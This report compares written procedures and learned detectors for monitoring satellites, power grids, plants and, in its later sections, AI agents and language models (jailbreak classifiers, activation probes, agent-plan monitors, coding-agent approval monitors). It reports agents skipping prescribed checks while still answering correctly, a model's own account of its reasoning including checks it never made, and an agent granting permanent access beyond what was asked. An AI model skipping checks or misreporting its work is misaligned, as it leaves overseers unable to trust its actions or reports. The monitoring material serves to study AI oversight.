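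The team found these losses by comparing the results with labelled recordings. In orbit, new data would have had no labels, so a detector that missed half the faults would have looked much like a detector on a healthy satellite. In one Airbus test, a model trained to detect overheating in a payload antenna scored 100 per cent on data from other satellites in the constellation, but none of those satellites had overheated, so a program that never raised an alert would have got the same score.

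The same project also found cases where a learned detector could have made up for a weakness in written checks. On one satellite, an operator set the on-board clock wrongly, so the software miscalculated the satellite's position in its orbit and turned the solar panels away from the Sun. The current from the panels fell to zero, but the written check monitored the battery's voltage. Only once the battery had drained far enough did the check switch off non-essential equipment and put the satellite into safe mode. The learned detector, tested afterwards on the recorded data, flagged the loss of current immediately.

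An earlier warning might have saved the overheating antenna. Ground staff could not see the problem for four hours because the satellite was out of contact, and by then the antenna was beyond repair. The learned model monitored 49 temperatures and, on most of them, flagged the rise before the point that engineers had marked as its start. But to prevent the damage, the detector would have to have been set up to switch the antenna off automatically, and its false alarms would then have interrupted the mission.

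All of this evidence comes from recorded data. The learned detectors that NASA and EUMETSAT run on live data only advise people, as do ERCOT's tools for grid dispatchers. When an advisory detector misses a fault, nobody receives a warning, and any later investigation is likely to focus on the equipment that broke. A shortage of public accident reports about learned monitors is therefore weak evidence that they are reliable, and may only mean that few of them can act alone.

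### Safeguards that would have changed the outcome

A heartbeat is a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals so that a separate device can raise an alarm when it stops. A heartbeat would have helped FirstEnergy only if it tested the whole path from a reading to the dispatcher's screen. A signal that showed only that the program was running would have continued after the restart at 15:08. A better heartbeat feeds in a harmless test event every minute and checks that the alarm appears. If three missing test alarms in a row had set off a buzzer, the dispatchers would have known by about 14:17, some 48 minutes before the first of the three major lines failed.

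Engineers can test a learned detector in the same way, by regularly feeding it a recording of a known fault and checking that its score still crosses the threshold. They should also keep the original training data and compare each new version's baseline with it. For the bearing that warms by 0.5°C a month, an alert set at 2°C above the original average would trigger after about four months, however often they retrained the detector.

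Hitomi needed an independent measurement. Its software was running and doing what its designers had specified, so a heartbeat would not have saved the satellite. JAXA now recommends that when a satellite cannot use its star tracker, the fault check should rely on something measured directly, such as the sun sensor's output or the electricity from the solar panels. JAXA also advises against letting software keep rejecting a sensor for a long time merely because the sensor disagrees with a calculation.

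Duplicate equipment gives less protection than it seems to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by learned models, notes that duplicates may share software, communications, calibration or power. If two sensors each miss one fault in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault about once in 10,000 faults. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, both will miss about one in 900. FirstEnergy's backup server shared the stalled program. Hitomi carried two star trackers, but JAXA was using only one that day because engineers had not finished adjusting the trackers' settings.

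A safe state also needs testing, since a fault in it can stay hidden until an emergency. For equipment that breaks at random and only reveals this in a test, the average share of time it spends broken is roughly

failure rate × time between tests / 2.

A shutdown valve that fails once every ten years on average is out of order about 5 per cent of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4 per cent of the time if it is tested monthly. Hitomi's settings were wrong from the moment they were uploaded, so a test after each change would have mattered more than regular tests. JAXA now requires engineers to use settings verified before launch or, where that is impossible, to try new settings on a simulator before sending them.

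Some systems have no simple safe state to test. The 2026 survey notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. The robot may have to put the load down before it stops, so enough of it must keep working to finish that movement. Power grids have no safe mode either.

The last safeguard is a trained person, who can step in only with enough information, time and authority. FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority to cut off some customers and, early in the afternoon, enough time to act, but they didn't know that their alarms had stopped. The refinery's operators had more information than they could use. Hitomi's ground staff had abnormal data on three occasions, but no clear instructions for responding to rejected star readings. Their training had covered launch day, the first day of critical operations and normal operations,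 but they had never rehearsed a change of thruster settings.

Rehearsals should include failures of the monitor as well as the equipment. An instructor could freeze the alarms on a simulator without telling the crew, then measure how long the crew takes to notice and whether it can run the system from raw readings. If the crew takes longer to notice than a fault takes to become critical, it cannot serve as the backup for that fault, and engineers have to provide an automatic backup that does not depend on the same monitor.

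## Can written procedures and learned components be combined?

A written check and a learned detector can compensate for each other's mistakes, as long as they don't make the same ones. Engineers can run the two side by side, or use written rules to limit what a learned component can do, so that its mistakes do little harm. More recently, they have also tried giving the written procedures to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and having it propose what to do.

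### Two monitors side by side

When two monitors cover the same equipment, engineers have to decide whether one alert is enough to raise the alarm. Suppose each monitor catches 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal checks, and their mistakes are independent. If either monitor can raise the alarm, the pair misses a fault only when both miss it, in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases, but false alarms nearly double. If both must alert, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent of normal checks, but the pair catches only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of faults.

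These figures are too good if the monitors tend to go wrong together. When each monitor misses a share *m* of faults and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*,

probability that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, 5.5 per cent of faults get past both monitors, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent. The same formula gives the rate at which both raise a false alarm.

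| Who can raise the alarm | Mistakes | Faults caught | False alarms per normal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | – | 90% | 1% |
| Either of two | Independent | 99% | 1.99% |
| Either of two | Correlation 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.5% |
| Both together | Independent | 81% | 0.01% |
| Both together | Correlation 0.5 | 85.5% | 0.5% |

At one check a minute, a single monitor raises about 14 false alarms a day. Requiring two monitors to agree cuts this to one a week if their mistakes are independent, but only to about seven a day if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor prevents no false alarms.

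Monitors that share a sensor or an estimate of the operating mode tend to go wrong together, as duplicate equipment does. On Ares I-X, where NASA used a failure model for known faults and IMS for unknown ones, changes in how technicians tested the rocket caused false alarms in both. Monitors with nothing in common can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and both monitors catch them all, while each independently catches 80 per cent of the rest. Each monitor misses 10 per cent of faults overall, but both miss 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent across all faults.

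Engineers can measure the correlation between a written procedure's misses and a learned detector's misses only by testing both on the same faults, and they need many faults. If the correlation is 0.5, about a third of tests with 20 faults would include no fault that both monitors missed, so their misses would look independent.

Stottler, Finnigan and colleagues (2025), who work for the company that owns the MAIFLOWER software, describe it in *Modular AI for Faults*. MAIFLOWER combines an engineers' model with a learned detector. They tested it on a simulated lunar rover with a 20-metre solar array that must stay within 3 degrees of vertical as it unrolls. The engineers' model calculates what each sensor should read. On flat ground, for example, each of the four wheels should carry a quarter of the weight. The learned detector calculates statistics such as the average and variance of recent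 readings, and flags values that were rare in fault-free data. If the two disagree, MAIFLOWER uses the result with the higher confidence.

This tie-break works only if a given confidence level implies the same accuracy in the detector and the engineers' model. If the detector reports 95 per cent confidence but is right 60 per cent of the time, the tie-break will favour it over a model that reports 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Stottler and colleagues also expect the engineers' model to cancel the detector's false alarms, because the model flags only readings that break one of its physical constraints. But a fault that nobody modelled may not break any of those constraints, so the model could also cancel the alerts that the detector is there to provide.

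In the simulation, the detector caught most soil collapses and slips within 0.2 seconds, and took 1.5 seconds to detect that the array was one degree off level. Stottler and colleagues report that the engineers' model found every fault, but their table of processing times has three blanks for the model. One blank is for a sensor that failed during a soil collapse, a case where the two monitors could easily disagree. The detector was also trained on data from the same simulator that produced the tests. Stottler and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates or count how often the monitors disagreed, so readers can't tell whether the pair did better than either one alone.

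Engineers can also use written rules and learned components in sequence. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that monitors the atomic clocks at ESA's deep-space ground stations. The clocks' records contained too little normal behaviour to train a detector on, so the developers combined forecasts of a timing value with checks for broken trends and for readings outside the specification. On past data, the tool found several known problems and one that the clock team had not noticed at the time, about a week ahead on average. Engineers who apply a written limit to a learned forecast can still read the limit and need to question only the forecast. The ageing correction on Sentinel-3 reverses the order, applying engineers' knowledge before the data reaches the learned detector.

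### A written envelope around a learned component

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s for using a complex controller that engineers cannot fully check. This controller, which may be learned, normally runs the system. A simple monitor checks whether the system is inside a written envelope of safe conditions. If the system is about to leave the envelope, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

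Suppose a learned controller sets the flow into a tank, and the backup controller does nothing except close the inlet valve. The tank can fill by at most 2 per cent of its capacity a minute, the monitor checks the level once a minute, the valve takes three minutes to close, and the level sensor can be wrong by 1 percentage point. The monitor has to hand over at

100 − 2 × (1 + 3) − 1 = 91 per cent.

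Even if the learned controller opens the valve fully just after a check, the backup has time to stop the tank from overflowing. More generally, let *R* be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in *R*.

Engineers therefore have to prove that the backup works from every state in *R* and that the monitor will always hand over before the system leaves *R*. They also have to show that the switch works and that the monitor and backup don't depend on anything the learned controller can disturb. They don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, which is the main attraction of the design. The proof for the tank needs one line of arithmetic and four measured quantities, even if the controller is a neural network with millions of weights.

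If the envelope is too loose, the guarantee is false. With a handover at 96 per cent, the tank could reach 96 + 1 + 8 = 105 per cent and overflow. If the envelope is too tight, the system is safe but the learned controller hardly ever runs. For example, if the learned controller works best with the tank between 75 and 85 per cent full and a cautious engineer sets the handover at 80 per cent, the backup would keep taking over during normal operation, disturbing the process each time. Engineers also need a separate, lower level for handing control back, or the two controllers would alternate every few minutes.

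The proof can also go out of date. If the valve wears until it takes six minutes to close, a handover at 91 per cent no longer prevents an overflow, because the tank could reach 91 + 1 + 14 = 106 per cent. The guarantee therefore depends on testing the valve regularly, and retesting the learned controller would not reveal this problem.

The backup can also be faulty. On Hitomi the handover worked, but the thruster safe mode that took over had the wrong settings. Power grids often lack a simple backup that works in every emergency, as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed. An envelope also covers only the hazards written into it, so the learned controller could keep the tank at the correct level while ruining the product inside.

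Engineers can restrict a learned detector's authority so that it can raise an alert or start a response earlier than the written limit would, but can never delay or block one that the limit triggers. If the detector stops working, the plant still has the protection it had before the detector was added.

Programmers have begun to put similar envelopes around language-model agents, which can call software tools to look things up or take actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tests a program that checks each of an agent's actions against written rules and blocks those that break them. The tests used customer-service procedures from seven areas, such as banks and libraries. Over three trials, results in each area varied by at most 0.4 percentage points with the program, compared with 2 to 4 points when the agent had the rules in its instructions or a second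 language model judged each action. In one area, blocking lowered the score from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent did not try again after a block, although it could have. Unlike Simplex, the program has no backup controller to finish the job after it blocks an action.

### A language model that reads the procedures

Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe an agent for satellite controllers in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*. They connected it to a NASA satellite simulator and tested it on one fault, a solar panel that lost half its output:

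1. Software compared the readings with fixed rules and raised an alert when the battery fell to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24.
2. The operator asked the agent for a diagnosis. The agent looked up the current readings, searched the written procedures and suggested that the solar array was producing too little power.
3. The operator asked how to reduce the load. The agent found the relevant procedure and proposed a command to switch off one non-essential device.
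4. The operator read the command and the reason for it, then clicked "Confirm".
5. The agent sent the command, and the battery's voltage fell more slowly or levelled off.

In this design, a written rule detects the fault, a language model finds and interprets the procedure, and a person approves the action. The parts worked together on one simulated fault, which is too little evidence to estimate how often they would do so. Campanelli and Hiebl leave measures such as diagnostic accuracy to future work.

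The agent's instructions require it to request confirmation with one tool before sending a command with another. If the instructions were the only safeguard, a model that didn't follow them could send a command that nobody had approved. Engineers can remove this risk by making the sending tool reject any command without a recorded confirmation, so that the written approval rule holds whatever the model does.

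ESA has also deployed a language-model "anomaly assistant" on working missions to help flight controllers diagnose problems, according to Campanelli and Hiebl. Policella and colleagues describe an assistant for ground-station engineers that searches past incident reports, logs, emails and chats. One language model writes an answer from the retrieved documents, and a second checks whether they support it. The second model can catch an invented cause but would miss a wrong one that an engineer wrote down years ago. The team was still working to reduce invented answers when it published the paper in 2025. Users insisted on always seeing a list of similar past incidents so they could check conclusions themselves.

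Grid dispatchers need even more help with reading. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages in 2023, according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a design for a control-room assistant from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The assistant would analyse the procedures, suggest actions and test them on a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid. A dispatcher would make the final decision, partly because the model is not legally accountable.

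Simulating each suggestion first could stop a bad one from reaching the dispatcher, but only if the simulation matches the real grid. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that utilities often use different grid models for planning and for live operation. In the only task that Choi and colleagues tested, a small language model matched equipment names between the two kinds of model, and a simulation with the converted data closely followed the original. This result provides no evidence about the quality of the assistant's advice in an emergency.

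A newer tool from the same laboratory, SEA-IT, applies a language model to grid alarms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, explains that SEA-IT runs on local computers because utilities avoid cloud services for security reasons. Choi gives no performance figures and lists obstacles to using AI in control rooms. For example, confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, and extreme events may not resemble anything the model was trained on.

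### Readable text, uncertain application

An auditor can read the procedures behind such an assistant as easily as before, and can find out who approved them, but can't tell from the text alone what the assistant will do. The software has to find the right passage, and the model has to interpret it, compare it with the current readings and choose a command. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the procedure is correct.

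Suppose the first page of a satellite's power procedure has a warning never to switch off device 3 in eclipse, because it powers the battery heaters, and the steps for reducing the load are on page four. Assistants of this kind usually split documents into short passages and give the model only those most similar to the question, so the model may receive page four without the warning. Its proposal could then violate an approved procedure while quoting it accurately, and an operator who saw the quotation would have a good reason to click "Confirm".

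When an ordinary program carries out a written rule, the auditor can read the exact rule that runs. With a language model, the auditor also needs a record of which passages the model received, which readings it looked up and which commands it sent. The model's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence, since it may include a check it never made.

### Do models carry out every step?

Researchers have tested this combination mainly on office procedures. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,800 tasks based on procedures for ten kinds of work, such as classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft. A language model and human reviewers created the procedures. Two types of agent completed 27 and 48 per cent of the tasks on average. Later models did better, though newer ones did not always beat older ones. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026)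 cites success rates of 72.4 per cent for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3 per cent for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure, but an ordinary accuracy score counts it as a success either way. Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models, ranging from a small one to Kimi K2.5, which they class as a frontier model. One procedure, "know your business", requires a series of checks on a company. When the agents had the whole procedure in their instructions, 31 to 49 per cent of their correct answers on this task, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped every prescribed check. The figure for Kimi K2.5 was 48 per cent.

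In a control room, such an agent might conclude that a valve is closed because valves in that situation usually are. It would be right most of the time but wrong in the rare case the check was written to catch. *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests agents against formal rules about the order of their actions, also found agents giving correct answers without the evidence to support them. Most violations in its tests involved steps in the wrong order. Such errors can be serious in a plant, where starting a pump before opening its outlet valve may damage the pump.

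Schabert and Peters then changed how the agents received the procedure. A server released one step at a time, giving out the next only after the agent had reported a result. The share of all runs in which an agent used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95 per cent, depending on the model, to 95–99 per cent. The share in which an agent answered correctly but used fewer than half of those tools fell from 2.1–4.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less.

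Using at least half of the expected tools is a low standard for a safety procedure. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs that used every expected tool, two of the four models did worse with the step-by-step method, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 89 to 83 per cent. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the steps or whether the agent used the results. The three larger models' overall accuracy was 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points lower with the step-by-step method, because an agent that sees only one step can't look ahead or work around a mistake in the procedure. The nuclear crews in the simulator study had to do this when their procedures did not fit the emergency.

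Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, went further and turned procedures into programs in which each check must return a verdict and a supporting excerpt from the data. They tested six models on 125 bank tasks in three ways: with the official text, with the whole program as text, and with software that showed the model only the current part of the program. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed correctly.

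| Model | Official text | Whole program as text | Program shown part by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

Showing the program part by part helped the stronger models and harmed the weaker ones. Schabert and Peters had found nearly the opposite, since their smallest model gained the most from receiving one step at a time. This may be because their server kept track of the procedure for the agent, whereas Yu and colleagues required the model to report when it entered and left each part of the program, which weaker models often failed to do. A utility therefore can't assume that a method that made one model more reliable will do the same for another.

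Yu and colleagues also chose not to block actions that broke the procedure. They argue that blocking is brittle when a customer changes their mind or the evidence arrives in an unexpected order. A model can therefore still skip a check, but the skipped check will show up in the log. This may be acceptable for a bank, which can often reverse a transaction. But an operator who learns from a log that a command was sent without a check may be too late to save the equipment.

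The best result so far comes from *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which people wrote a decision tree for working out a power system's operating mode. Its steps are simple questions, such as whether the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt. A language model using the tree got all 350 steps right over 50 tasks. The same model failed to give correct results without it.

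A perfect score on 350 steps does not rule out mistakes. If the steps are independent, it shows with 95 per cent confidence that the model's error rate is below about 0.85 per cent. A monitor that ran the seven-step tree every minute would carry out 10,080 steps a day, so the test result is consistent with up to 86 mistakes a day. Ordinary code could compare a voltage with 1 volt without such mistakes. Di and colleagues recommend that people write the tree, because language models cannot yet reliably extract the rules from design documents.

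Few of these tests resemble work in a control room. *PHMForge* (2026) comes closer, with 99 tasks about the health of industrial equipment, such as diagnosing faults and estimating how long a part will last. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6 per cent of them, below the figure of about 85 per cent that the paper gives as the usual requirement for unsupervised industrial use. Newer models are considerably stronger, so an operator should test a current model. *MANTRA* (2026) describes software that turns a procedure manual into tests that a computer can mark, which could make it easier for a plant to test models on its own procedures.

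### Reading the telemetry

An assistant that follows procedures well may still misread the data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, on simulated satellite data. The faults included frozen sensor readings, constant errors and slow drift.

With a single variable, the models classified about 70 per cent of time windows correctly when they predicted the next readings and software flagged large errors. With several variables, their accuracy was between 41 and 57 per cent. Half the test data was anomalous, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The models often misclassified normal changes in other variables as faults. The tests with several variables also gave them at most ten seconds of data, compared with more than eight minutes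 for a single variable, and a slow drift is hard to detect in ten seconds.

GCAD, a dedicated learned detector, had average F1 scores above 0.9 on the same multivariate tasks, where neither language model averaged more than 0.57. But GCAD scored zero on a frozen sensor when it had only that sensor's readings. A written rule that flags a reading when it stops changing could catch that fault, so the two approaches would complement each other here.

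Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3 on data from a real satellite whose gyroscope failed in July 2022. It raised two false alarms, then flagged the fault promptly. Adding an example of normal data to its instructions removed the false alarms, while retrieving similar past data for comparison made the false alarms worse. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. But the team had ruled out commercial models because confidential telemetry could not leave its own computers, and many operators face the same restriction.

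An assistant that is usually right can still be too unreliable for a task that requires it to be right every time. If it proposes the right command 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets five requests in a row right only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Operators could measure its consistency by replaying one recorded fault 100 times with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as listing the readings in a different order, and counting how often it proposes the right command.

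## Are AI systems monitored by written rules or by trained classifiers?

AI companies use both, often within the same monitor. A written-policy monitor applies rules supplied as text or code when it runs. A trained monitor learns its criteria from examples during training and receives no rules afterwards.

Most of these monitors watch language models, or agents that act through tool calls (requests to run a command, edit a file or send a message). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes monitoring of a model's outputs, reasoning, actions and internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Companies also monitor inputs, such as users' requests.

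Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a database and the agent decides to delete old customer records. A monitor could check the user's request, the reasoning the agent writes before it acts, the model's activations during that reasoning, the delete command, or the agent's final report, although checking the report would be too late to prevent the deletion.

A monitor can log a problem for later review, ask a person, or block the action. Some monitors can also send the plan back to the agent with a request to revise it. Logging doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't prevent harm. Blocking does, but every false alarm then stops legitimate work.

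### Rules written as code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

1. The agent plans a transfer, which triggers the rule.
2. Before the money moves, software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member.
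3. If not, the software pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm.
4. The transfer goes ahead only if the user approves.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or tell the language model to reconsider.

Writing the check is the hard part. One rule lets a robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants. In a test of a robot agent, that rule alone covered 96 of 250 hazardous tasks. With all 12 rules, the agent completed none of the hazardous tasks, down from as much as 79 per cent in the worst category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

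Wang and colleagues also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79 per cent. In two categories, which accounted for 58 attempts, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw it had been told to include. The rules flagged 91 per cent of the remaining attempts. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, which gives a precision of about 83 per cent. Every instruction was meant to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. The rule writers also worked from descriptions of the risks in the test, much as the Ares I-X failure model already contained the faults that NASA simulated.

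Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, while a coding task took 25 seconds on average. Writing the rules takes far longer, so the team also had OpenAI's o1 language model write them. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in new cases. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

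### A model that reads the policy

It is hard to write code that checks whether a product review looks fake, because the answer depends on what the text means. A language model can instead apply a written description of fake reviews. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that classify content this way. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of content, and it returns a label with its reasoning. The developer's own software then blocks the content, logs it or does nothing.

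To train a conventional classifier, people label thousands of examples according to the policy. The classifier learns patterns that separate the acceptable examples from the rest, but it is never given the policy itself. If the policy changes, developers have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard they only edit the policy text.

The model's interpretation of that text is still learned. OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgements. As with language models that apply plant or flight procedures, an auditor therefore can't tell from the text alone what the model will do.

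OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3 per cent for accuracy on an internal test with several policies at once. GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2 per cent, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent. The test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each policy would score about 46 per cent. On two other sets of messages, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 per cent.

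OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. The policy-based model is more useful when a risk is new, the rules change quickly or there are too few examples to train on. Labelled examples gave detectors a similar advantage on the OPS-SAT satellite data.

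Reasoning about every message takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of the total. OpenAI therefore uses small trained classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait but may see part of an answer before it intervenes.

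### A classifier trained on written principles

Anthropic also starts from written principles but uses them to produce training data. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

1. People write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted categories of content.
2. A language model generates large numbers of examples for these categories.
3. Engineers add variations of the examples and a large pool of harmless text.
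4. They train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answer as it appears.

The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give dangerous information despite its safeguards. The original system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set out to reduce both.

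They first replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each answer together with the request. They then added a first stage, a classifier that uses less compute and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to the other. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which uses even less compute. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

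| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures in test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

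The newer design clearly uses much less computing, but the improvement in protection is less certain. Its one failure in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is higher than the older design's measured rate of 19 per million.

The refusal rate is only an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic, because some refusals are correct. The final system refused slightly more than the version before it. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073 per cent of traffic instead of the original 0.38 per cent, so most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent probably didn't come from the new design.

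### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a very small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as its input. For each token (a word or part of a word), it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score:

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The formula from the earlier bearing example then turns this score into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

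Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to score it token by token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and the user goes on to ask about a weapon in only one of them, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm during the shared opening.

The team made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position's error by how strongly the probe predicted harm there:

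weight at position *t* = *e*^(*z̄ₜ*) / sum of *e*^(*z̄*) over all positions,

where *z̄* is the averaged score. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8 per cent of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening as harmless and still learn from the part where the conversation changes. If the conversation is harmless throughout, a confident prediction of harm gets a heavy penalty.

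On its own, the probe nearly matched the small classifier at detecting jailbreaks in recorded conversations, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The final system therefore uses it mainly to choose what to check further. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls the classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores helps because their mistakes are less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial that doesn't affect users. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of traffic, or 55,000 of every million exchanges, to the classifier for a second check. The system would have refused about 500 of every million.

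A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so engineers have to train a new one for each new model. A company that uses another company's model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations, so it can't build a probe.

### A small rule set with a learned score

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a monitor that checks an agent's whole plan before any step runs. Nine written rules cover matters such as permissions, irreversible actions and spending. A separate program looks for passwords and sensitive files in the details of each step. Both grade their findings by severity. A learned formula then gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1 based on nine features, including the number of steps and whether any step deletes something.

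A written policy combines the findings and the score. The software applies the first row that fits:

| Most serious written finding | Learned score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more critical | Any | Block |
| One critical | 0.75 or more | Block |
| One critical | Below 0.75 | Ask the user |
| High | Any | Ask the user |
| Medium | Any | Return the plan for revision |
| Low or none | 0.70 or more | Ask the user |
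| Low or none | Below 0.70 | Allow |

The team argues that the rules make the monitor auditable and that the score allows a graded response. They tested what each part contributes by removing parts in turn and running the monitor on 128 synthetic plans. The rules alone caught 94 per cent of unsafe plans and interrupted one of the 25 safe ones, and adding the score changed neither figure.

The score did improve the choice of response. It moved 35 plans from "ask the user" to "block", which was correct for all 35, and this raised the share of plans given the correct response from 37 to 64 per cent. The result supports the claim about graded responses only weakly, because each of the 35 plans had exactly one critical finding, and a written rule that blocked every plan with a critical finding would have got them right too. Such a rule might have wrongly blocked other plans, but the team didn't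 test one.

Hossain and colleagues didn't ask anyone to audit the monitor, and they leave testing its explanations on people to future work. Four of the five learned classifiers they tried without the written policy found unsafe plans about as well as NEXUS, with F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97 compared with 0.95, though the best of them used counts from the program that looks for passwords and sensitive files. The case for the rules is therefore that people can read them, but the rules only partly explain the final decision. If a plan has one critical finding, a score of 0.76 blocks it and a score of 0.74 sends it to the user. An auditor would have to recalculate the score to explain the outcome fully, which is feasible with nine features.

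On R-Judge, a public set of 564 agent records, NEXUS scored 0.861 and the rules alone scored 0.849. The gain seems to have come from a new written rule, not the learned score. In one record, a user wanted to give a guest access to a smart lock between 2 and 3 pm, but the agent granted permanent access. The new rule requires confirmation whenever an agent grants permanent access.

NEXUS did worse on 200 harder plans that didn't share the rules' vocabulary. It reportedly chose the correct response for 43.5 per cent of them, though the paper's table of outcomes implies 48.5 per cent. It interrupted 16 of the 35 safe plans and allowed 23 of the 165 that needed some intervention. It never asked for a revision, which was the correct response for 40 plans. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose language model, chose correctly for 55.5 per cent of the plans but took over a second for each, while NEXUS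 took 0.2 milliseconds.

### How companies monitor their coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and they accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that replaces most of these approvals:

1. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Users can add narrow rules of their own.
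2. The agent can edit files within its project without a check, because users can review the changes and undo them.
3. For every other action, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies written criteria and gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the same model checks the action again, this time with reasoning.

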